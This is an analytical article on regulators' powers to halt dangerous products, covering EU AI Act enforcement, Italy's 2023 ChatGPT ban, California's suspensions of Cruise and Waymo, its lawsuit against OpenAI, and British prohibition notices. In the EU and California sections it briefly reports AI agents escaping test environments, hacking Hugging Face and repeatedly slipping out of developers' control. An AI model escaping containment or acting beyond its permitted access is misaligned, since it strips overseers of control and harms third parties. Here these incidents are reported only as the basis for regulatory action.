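A national authority generally cannot use Article 79 against ChatGPT or Claude, because the July amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. One office will probably build more expertise than 27 authorities, but four months is a long time to wait if a system is dangerous.

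The AI Office has a market surveillance authority's powers over these systems, so it can restrict or withdraw them. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores certain orders. These powers would be of limited use against a chatbot that helps people with weapons, because the rules that currently apply to chatbots mostly concern other things. The model's developer has the duty to control that sort of danger.

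### How the Commission evaluates a model

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check the developer's compliance when its documents are insufficient.

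An outside evaluator's finding could start this process. The Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. If METR published an alarming result, the panel could pass it on with the reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office would not have to act on the alert, but it would have the legal power to investigate whether the result was right.

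That power goes well beyond what evaluators have negotiated with the companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, says access can include a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

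The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo while they work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Requiring independence is sensible, but the organisations with the most experience of frontier models tend to have gained that experience by working with the companies that develop them.

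### Whether a "request" binds at once

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, which is a formal discussion with the developer about the problem and possible fixes. If the developer offers suitable commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which a company can settle without the Commission finding that it broke the law.

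Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so the Commission would need to show only that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate". A developer could reasonably argue that withdrawal, the harshest measure, should not require less evidence than mitigation.

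A developer probably must comply with a "request" under Article 93 by whatever deadline the Commission sets, even if it disputes the finding. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. By contrast, when a reply is voluntary, the Act uses different language. For AI systems, it requires the AI Office to tell companies that they have no obligation to answer a "simple request" for information. Article 93 has no equivalent provision.

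Enforcement would be slow, though. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules on setting the amount, but it does not clearly authorise them or give a rate. A developer that kept its model online could therefore risk one large fine much later, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let penalties build up every day.

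Article 94 gives model developers the same protections that other companies have under the 2019 regulation, so the Commission should normally give a developer at least 10 working days to be heard before it requests a withdrawal. A 21-day period applies later, when the Commission is considering a fine.

The developer also has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the complete documents, and they may not share them with the developer. This protects a rival or whistleblower who supplied evidence, but it could also mean that the engineers best able to rerun a test never see exactly how the tester ran it.

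Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, challenging a request in court would not suspend it unless the court ordered otherwise. A developer seeking suspension must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm while waiting for a ruling, and the judge then weighs the competing interests. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable, since it can be compensated later. A large developer might therefore struggle to get a suspension even with a good case, while a small one whose survival was at stake would have a better chance.

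A court would first have to decide whether a developer can challenge a request at all. EU courts review measures that have binding legal effects, and the threat of a fine should be enough to give a request such effects. If the Commission argued that a request was only an invitation, it would be hard to justify fining anyone for declining it.

### The Commission's emergency power

The July procedural rules let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures against a developer before opening formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the developer has fully answered it. The rules entered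 into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

This is the closest European equivalent to a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, but it has no expiry date. The rules also set no deadline for a hearing on the interim measures themselves. A developer could rely on its general right to a prompt review after an urgent decision, but might have to argue without the Commission's file, because developers get access to it only with the preliminary findings.

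The power may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission wrote these rules under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures, nor does the part of the Act on supervising models. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the EU's legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn, and that the rules only explain how to do this quickly. The developer's argument has some force, because the Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal after an optional dialogue, while the rules let it order one before proceedings begin.

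Two gaps in the drafting make the power even less certain. Article 101 lists the failures that can lead to a fine but does not expressly mention disobeying an interim measure. The rules also allow interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so the Commission might lose this option by opening a formal case. It could still make an Article 93 request.

### The first investigations

The Commission's first test came when AI models broke out of test environments during the summer. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. At the end of July, two days before the new powers began, officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally.

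In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. It had decided that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

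On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine but would not restrict the companies' models.

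The Commission has moved much more slowly than the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. It has been collecting evidence for more than four months, and the models have stayed available. That seems reasonable for incidents that are over, since taking a model off the European market would not undo a past break-in. The Commission's pace here is a weaker guide to how quickly it would act on a continuing danger.

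Formal proceedings would not guarantee a quick result either. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened several cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The unit that oversees the most capable models is also small. Christoph cites a recommendation to increase the AI Office's staff for supervising models to at least 160 by 2030.

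### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing on a model before its release. Some lawyers conclude that the Act cannot cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official interprets the Act differently, saying that it does not apply during the test but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example.

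The lawyers' reading follows the wording of the exemption more closely, but it would allow a developer to let an unreleased model break into one company after another without breaching the Act, as long as the developer never put the model on sale. The official's reading avoids this, but the Act would not yet apply before a model escapes, which is when the developer has to contain it.

Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That describes what went wrong more accurately, but it also comes closest to regulating the activity the exemption protects. The Commission could make this argument more easily about any model already on the market during the test, because the exemption covers only work done before release. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing raises much the same problem in the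 United States.

The dates could also matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents in July and the power to fine model developers began on 2 August. Either company could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for earlier events. The Commission might respond by focusing on weaknesses in risk management that continued into August. It could also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to the October requests, whatever the courts decided about the incidents.

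### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT long before the AI Act's powers existed. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets authorities temporarily ban a company from using personal data. The case concerned privacy rather than dangerous capabilities, but it went through every stage from an urgent order to a final court judgment.

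On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after reading press reports about it (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Beyond the bug, it objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages.

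The order barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It did not explicitly require a shutdown, but ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI could limit its shutdown to one country, whereas Anthropic shut out every user after the June 2026 order.

OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante issued a second decision, which suspended the ban and listed measures OpenAI had to take, most of them by 30 April. These included publishing a clear privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users their age. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the ban.

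The Cross-Border Data Forum, which tracks data protection law, credits the order with getting OpenAI to add a new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks to a service used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, but it had not made them before the ban, and the threat of losing the Italian market gave it a strong reason to act quickly.

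The facts were also unusually easy to check. Anyone could see whether ChatGPT had a privacy notice or asked users their age, and OpenAI could add both without retraining its model. It is much harder to confirm that a model's safeguards might fail against a skilled attacker, or that the developer has fixed the problem. The Italian case therefore supports acting first most strongly where the authority can identify a specific fault and a practical remedy.

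When ChatGPT came back, the Garante had still not decided whether OpenAI's training had a lawful basis. It later found that OpenAI had not run the required campaign, and it fined the company for this instead of reimposing the ban, so Italians could keep using the service while the dispute continued.

A temporary ban can last much longer if the company does not cooperate. In January 2025 the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as ongoing.

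### The fine and the Rome judgment

The fine came from separate proceedings, which the Garante opened on 26 January 2024, nine months after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI defended itself in writing in March and at a hearing in April. In a decision dated 2 November and announced in December, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

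The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the Garante's findings. OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, had not identified a legal basis before using personal data for training, had given people inadequate information, had no system for checking ages, and had not run the 2023 campaign. The Garante took OpenAI's cooperation into account when it set the fine, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

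OpenAI asked the court to cancel the fine and the new campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. Under Italian law, the challenge automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the judge also suspended the fine while the case was pending, on condition that OpenAI provided a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million.

This protected both sides, because OpenAI did not have to pay before the ruling and the Garante was sure to get the money if it won. A court cannot protect both sides this way when it reviews a restriction on a service. The company loses users it may never win back if the restriction stays in force, and the public bears the risk until the ruling if the court lifts it.

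On 18 March 2026 the court cancelled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU establishment in one country deals chiefly with that country's regulator, even if its service affects people elsewhere. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the pending case to Ireland.

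The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before that date, and that it had sent Ireland the ones that were continuing. The court disagreed, relying heavily on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. In the court's view, a case belongs to whichever regulator has authority at the time of the final decision, even if the company committed the breach earlier. Otherwise a court would have to examine the breaches in detail to determine which regulator could examine them. On this reasoning, the Garante would have kept the case if it had finished before 15 February 2024, but it had opened the sanction proceedings only 20 days earlier.

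The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds, which included challenges to the findings on training data, transparency and age checks, because the first ground was enough to decide the case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Neither the fine nor the judgment therefore establishes whether OpenAI broke the law.

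The judgment did not cancel the 2023 restriction either. OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision, and the restriction had ended long before. The court's reasoning also gives little ground to think the Garante lacked authority in March 2023, because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised EU establishment. Even now, the GDPR lets a national regulator take urgent provisional measures in its own country, for up to three months, against a company that another regulator supervises.

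Almost exactly three years passed between the restriction and the judgment. If OpenAI could have waited for a court to rule on the Garante's concerns before changing anything, Italian users would still have been without a privacy notice in 2026. Keeping ChatGPT offline until the judgment would have denied it to Italians for three years, and the court would still not have decided whether the Garante was right. The restriction worked because the Garante tied ChatGPT's return to specific changes that OpenAI could make in a few weeks.

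## California's power to suspend driverless cars at once

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can order a company's driverless cars off public roads immediately, without going to court, and hear the company's objections afterwards. It did this to the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, and in November 2026 it barred another robotaxi company, Waymo, from freeways. The state has no comparable permit system for AI models, so its Attorney General had to sue OpenAI to seek changes in how the company develops and tests them.

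### How the suspension rule works

A company needs a DMV permit before it can offer driverless rides, and for most vehicles it must first complete at least 50,000 miles of autonomous test driving. The DMV's power to suspend therefore applies to cars it has already approved. The permit requirement also makes a suspension easy to enforce, because police can impound a car that operates under a suspended permit.

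The California DMV announced its current rules in April 2026 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* normally requires 30 days' written notice before a suspension. If a company asks for a hearing within 10 days, the DMV must hold it before the suspension starts, and must postpone the suspension if it has not ruled by then. Under this procedure, the cars keep running during the dispute.

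The exception is section 228.24(b), under which the DMV "may immediately suspend, revoke or impose an operational restriction" on a permit. The broadest ground is that the company's driverless service "poses an imminent hazard", which doesn't require an injury or a violation of another rule. The DMV can also act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if its cars are under an open federal recall of their self-driving system. A suspension based on a recall covers only the recalled cars, and the DMV doesn't have to run its own tests first.

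The company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The company must comply in the meantime, because "a request for hearing does not stay the suspension, revocation, or restriction." The DMV's director or an employee chosen by the director conducts the hearing, so the company is asking the DMV to overrule itself. The rule also limits the hearing to the listed grounds for an order, so a company could dispute that its cars were an imminent hazard but might not be able to argue that a milder order would have been enough.

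A company can get its permit back without winning a hearing by showing the DMV how it has addressed the problem. The DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied. But the order has no expiry date and the DMV has no deadline for answering, so a company that fixed its cars in a week could still wait months for permission to use them. The FRONTIER Act would require a written answer within 14 days.

### Cruise in October 2023

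On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

DMV officials met Cruise the next day. They later wrote that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. They learned about it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the company's cars were not safe for public operation and that it had misrepresented safety information.

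The suspension took effect at once, but it came 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. An act-first rule removes the wait for a hearing, but a regulator still needs time to find out what happened. Cruise's failure to describe the dragging probably added to that time.

The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to test cars with nobody inside, while letting it continue tests with a safety driver. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the first suspension and 60 days on the second. Cruise publicly insisted that it had shown officials the full video, but it did not appeal. Instead, it stopped its driverless cars across the country and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators.

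The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In findings that Cruise published, they concluded that staff had played the full video for officials, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented the DMV from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but nobody at the meeting pointed this out. The lawyers did not find enough evidence to conclude that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone.

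Both sides could therefore have been telling the truth about the video. This might not have helped Cruise at a hearing, because the DMV complained that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, and the ground quoted in the order did not mention intent. The lawyers called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound".

Cruise paid for this investigation, and it had gaps. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the lawyers were still reviewing documents and that some employees were unavailable for interviews. Luu's notes on the report add that the lawyers interviewed no regulators. They also quote a message Cruise staff exchanged after the DMV meeting, which listed the concern that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". So at least some staff knew that officials had missed the most important fact.

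The evidence about the car was clearer. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall. The finding and the recall support the DMV's concern about how the cars behaved after hitting someone, but they do not establish that the whole fleet was too dangerous to operate. Quinn Emanuel left that question to safety engineers, and no hearing decided it.

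Two other authorities later penalised Cruise for withholding or misreporting information. In June 2024 it agreed to pay the state utilities commission $112,500, the maximum penalty, for withholding information for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). That November, it admitted submitting a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states that the written report left out the dragging, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Both cases make the DMV's account of its meeting with Cruise easier to believe, though neither settled what happened there.

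### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones well before the DMV's order. After several incidents in April and May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It returned to freeways in July with changes that were supposed to solve the problem.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

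The order is easier to defend because Waymo had already tried pausing, correcting its software and returning, and its cars were soon driving into construction zones again. That failure also suggests that the DMV should want more than a description of the next fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

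Waymo went further than the order required by also stopping driverless freeway rides that day in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* quotes a company statement saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. The wider pause was sensible, since a car that misreads a closure in California could easily do the same in Arizona. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its city-street service, which provided more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

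The public did not learn of the order until 17 November. If Waymo received it on the day it was issued, the five days for requesting a hearing had passed by then. In its public statements, Waymo emphasises working with the DMV to get back on freeways and does not say that the DMV was wrong.

### Why a good average record did not answer the finding

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports both the DMV's order and Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, while the order concerns only freeways. A company's cars can be very safe overall and still be dangerous on one kind of road, especially if they drive relatively few miles there.

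Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not by itself rule out a freeway crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road, or 100 crashes over 100 million miles. With 82% fewer, Waymo would have 18 over the same distance. If eight of those happened in 95 million miles of city driving, the other 10 happened in only 5 million freeway miles. That is two per million miles, or twice the human rate. Apart from the 82%, these numbers are invented, and Waymo's real freeway record may be much better.

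Crash figures also leave out near misses. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone still endangers the workers there, but it adds nothing to the injury count. The DMV relied on repeated incidents of this kind, so Waymo would need to answer with evidence about construction zones. An AI developer has a similar problem if it answers a finding about one jailbreak with its model's overall refusal rate.

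The 82% figure is more useful for deciding how much of the service to stop. If it is accurate, taking Waymo off city streets as well would have moved many passengers into cars that crash more often. The freeway ban may do some of the same harm, because people who still need those trips will mostly go with human drivers. Crash rates for freeways alone would help the DMV judge the size of that harm.

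### A whole permit and one class of road

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety concern | A car dragged a pedestrian after a collision | Cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | Six days after the Route 101 incident |
| What had to stop | All driverless rides and driverless testing in California | Driverless rides and testing on California freeways |
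| What could continue | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless rides on city streets |

The difference in scope fits the difference in the companies' failures. A Cruise car could hit a pedestrian and misjudge the collision on almost any street, so closing one class of road would have left most of the danger. The DMV also believed that Cruise had withheld information, so it had reason to doubt the company's other claims about its cars. Waymo's most serious recent failures had happened on freeways, and the DMV did not accuse it of hiding them.

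The DMV also had fewer options in 2023. *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, then provided for suspending or revoking a permit. The 2026 version expressly allows restrictions by area, type of road, weather, hours or fleet size. It is hard to know whether the DMV would have chosen a narrower order for Cruise if the older rule had offered one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

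On 16 November 2026, five days after the Waymo order, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

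Bonta claims in the suit that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. On nuisance, he argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The DMV's rule doesn't require the agency to weigh harm against social value before taking a car off the road.

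Bonta wants injunctions, court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. He also wants the company to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation proven at trial. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. A court might count the violations quite differently, but if the total were $400,000, the injunctions would matter far more than the penalties.

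Neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a request for a preliminary injunction, which could restrict OpenAI before trial. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

The DMV ordered Waymo off freeways within a week of the incidents, while Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and must still persuade a court. Part of the delay is understandable, because Bonta was investigating a long series of incidents and the attack on Hugging Face was over. The slower route also benefits both sides, because if the case reaches judgment on its merits, an independent judge will have decided whether OpenAI's testing was unlawful. Cruise lost its permit without any independent ruling on whether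 its cars were unsafe.

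## British prohibition notices and the Chevron ruling on later evidence

In California the DMV hears challenges to its own suspension orders, but in Britain an independent tribunal hears challenges to workplace safety orders. A British inspector can stop a dangerous activity immediately, and the employer can then ask the tribunal to cancel the order. In the 2018 Chevron case, which concerned corroded stairs on an offshore installation, the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal may use evidence the inspector did not have, including tests done months later. A tribunal can therefore cancel an order that the inspector was right to make at the time.

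### How an inspector stops an activity

Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector believes the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice does not require an accident or a breach of any rule, whereas Article 79 of the EU's AI Act requires a breach.

A prohibition notice must identify what creates the risk, and it bans the activity until the employer has fixed the problem. If the inspector declares that the notice has immediate effect, the activity must stop at once. Ignoring the notice is a crime, and an employer who ignored it can still be guilty even if a tribunal later cancels the notice.

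Inspectors also have a milder tool, the improvement notice. Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector who thinks an employer is breaking safety law, or has broken it and will probably do so again, can set a deadline for fixing the problem.

Suppose an inspector visits a factory on 1 June and serves both kinds of notice. The improvement notice requires better records of machine checks, and the prohibition notice bans the use of a press that has no guard. The employer has 21 days to appeal against either, counting the day of service, so the last day is 21 June.

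The deadline for the records cannot fall before the appeal period ends. If the employer appeals on 20 June, section 24 of the Act suspends the improvement notice until the appeal is over. The press must stop on 1 June and stay stopped during an appeal, unless the employer asks the tribunal to suspend the prohibition notice and the tribunal agrees. That suspension starts only from the tribunal's decision. The difference makes sense because someone could lose a hand if the press ran for one more day, while a few more months of poor records will probably hurt nobody.

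Appeals go to an employment tribunal, which mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. Appealing is fairly simple. Doyle and Simon (2025), in *Making a Statutory Appeal Falling Within the Jurisdiction of the Employment Tribunal*, explain that employers need not use a particular form, and they dropped references to fees from their guidance after a 2017 Supreme Court ruling. But the time limit is strict. In a case summarised in Employment Cases Update's *Evans (HM Inspector of Health and Safety) v Petrofac Facilities Management Ltd*, the employer appealed on what it thought was the last day. The tribunal found the appeal late but allowed it anyway, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision. The limit moved to regulation 14A of the 2013 tribunal regulations in January 2025, according to Walker and Clarke (2024), in *Joint ET Presidents letter to user groups*.

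At the hearing, the inspector's side must show that the risk more likely than not existed, according to 2 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers. The tribunal can confirm, change or cancel the notice, but it cannot award compensation under section 24.

An employer can also restart the activity by fixing the problem. But an employer who thinks there was never a problem can only appeal, because the Act does not let an inspector withdraw a notice that took effect immediately. This limit became important in the Chevron case.

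### The stairs to the helideck

According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), an inspector named Conner and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron-operated installation in the North Sea in April 2013. People mainly reached it by helicopter, so in an evacuation they depended on the stairs and walkways to the helideck. The inspectors thought corrosion had weakened their steel so badly that someone could fall through, and Conner served a prohibition notice.

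Chevron appealed in May. In July it removed the metalwork and sent it for testing, and an expert reported the results in March 2014. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had hit with a fire axe to see how corroded it was. That panel might well have passed too, but the damage made it impossible to tell.

The tribunal decided the case both with and without the test results, in case a higher court disagreed about the law. On the information that Conner had or should have had, it would have kept the notice with some changes. With the test results, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury when Conner served the notice, so it cancelled the notice. Conner appealed to Scotland's Court of Session and lost, then lost again at the Supreme Court in February 2018, almost five years after the inspection.

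### A reasonable order and a correct one

Both sides agreed that the tribunal had to form its own view of the facts, giving weight to the inspector's expertise. They also agreed that it should consider the risk as it stood on the day of the notice. They disagreed only about whether it could use evidence that came to light afterwards.

Conner relied on a 2015 Court of Appeal decision about Rotary Yorkshire. SHP Online, a trade publication, reports that an inspector had served a notice because the company could not prove that day that some electrical conductors were dead. A test the next day showed that they were. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that an inspector has to prevent injuries in what may be an emergency, so a tribunal should ask only whether the facts the inspector knew, or ought to have known, justified the notice. The inspector might have had a duty to act even if the danger turned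 out not to exist. Cancelling the notice could then suggest that the inspector had done something wrong.

Conner also argued that allowing later evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. He said a narrow appeal would do employers little harm in practice, because an inspector who saw convincing proof of safety would not enforce the notice. The notice would stay on the public database, since the inspector had been right to serve it on the information available at the time.

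Chevron argued that the tribunal should decide whether the risk had existed, using all the evidence available by the time of the hearing. Lord Carloway agreed in the Court of Session, objecting that under the narrower approach an appeal would fail even if the employer could prove that the inspector had the facts wrong.

The Supreme Court unanimously agreed. Lady Black wrote in the judgment that an inspector's opinion is enough to create a notice, but the employer appeals against the notice, not the opinion. She added that, because an inspector cannot withdraw an immediate notice, an employer with conclusive proof would have no way to remove it under Conner's approach and might even have to carry out unnecessary repairs. A promise not to enforce the notice would leave the employer's reputation damaged and a prosecution possible, however unlikely. Some inspectors might also reject the new evidence,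 and someone would still have to settle the dispute.

The two approaches give different results only when the inspector's judgement and the facts point in different directions.

| What the inspector did | What the facts were | Conner's approach | The Supreme Court's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted reasonably | The risk existed | Notice stands | Notice stands |
| Acted reasonably | There was no risk | Notice stands | Tribunal cancels it |
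| Acted on too little evidence | The risk existed | Tribunal cancels it | Notice can stand |
| Acted on too little evidence | There was no risk | Tribunal cancels it | Tribunal cancels it |

Chevron's case is in the second row. The third row follows from the Court's reasoning, although the Court did not have to decide such a case. If a tribunal may consider all the evidence about the risk, that should include evidence that helps the inspector. *Notice of appeal*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, already allows for inspectors gathering more evidence after they serve a notice.

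Lady Black stressed that cancelling a notice is no criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently and without full information. Conner could not have waited for laboratory tests on the stairs before deciding whether people should walk on them. Lady Black thought inspectors might feel freer to act knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake. That is plausible, because a notice protects people from the day it takes effect, whatever happens on appeal.

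The correction is incomplete, though, because the expert's report came out 11 months after the inspection and the notice could not have been cancelled on that evidence any earlier. The main benefit to the employer may be to its reputation. HSE waits for the appeal process before adding a notice to its public database, and leaves the notice off if the employer wins. Conner's side said that employers very commonly appeal for this reason.

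An inspector can sometimes use a milder order instead of a prohibition notice. In the Rotary Yorkshire case, a judge who heard the case before it reached the Court of Appeal pointed out that the inspector could have required the company to leave the area undisturbed until someone tested the conductors. That would have protected people for the day it took to get an answer.

### How often employers appeal, and how often they win

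HSE issued more than 4,400 notices in 2024/25, including about 1,200 prohibition notices. The law firm DAC Beachcroft puts the previous year's figures at about 7,000 and 1,800. HSE's main performance figures for 2025/26 include the number of inspections (14,927), recruitment times and calls answered, but not the number of notices appealed or cancelled (HSE, 2026).

More helpful figures, for 1975 to 1982, appear in a minister's written answer in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Over those eight years the authorities issued 110,040 notices. Employers brought 868 appeals, against about 0.8% of notices, and 47 succeeded, which is roughly one for every 2,300 notices. In 1982 alone there were 15,986 notices, 220 appeals and 11 successes. The figures combine improvement and prohibition notices, so the rates for prohibition notices alone could be quite different.

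These numbers may overstate how often inspectors were right. An earlier answer in Hansard (1983) gives more detail about the 422 appeals that employers brought between 1976 and 1980. Employers withdrew 300, and tribunals dismissed 94 and upheld 28. Employers therefore won only 7% of the appeals they brought, but 23% of those that a tribunal decided.

Neither percentage measures how often inspectors were wrong. Employers with strong evidence were probably more likely to continue to a hearing, which would raise the 23%. Some of the employers who withdrew may have fixed the problem or lost interest, and some may have appealed against an improvement notice mainly to gain time.

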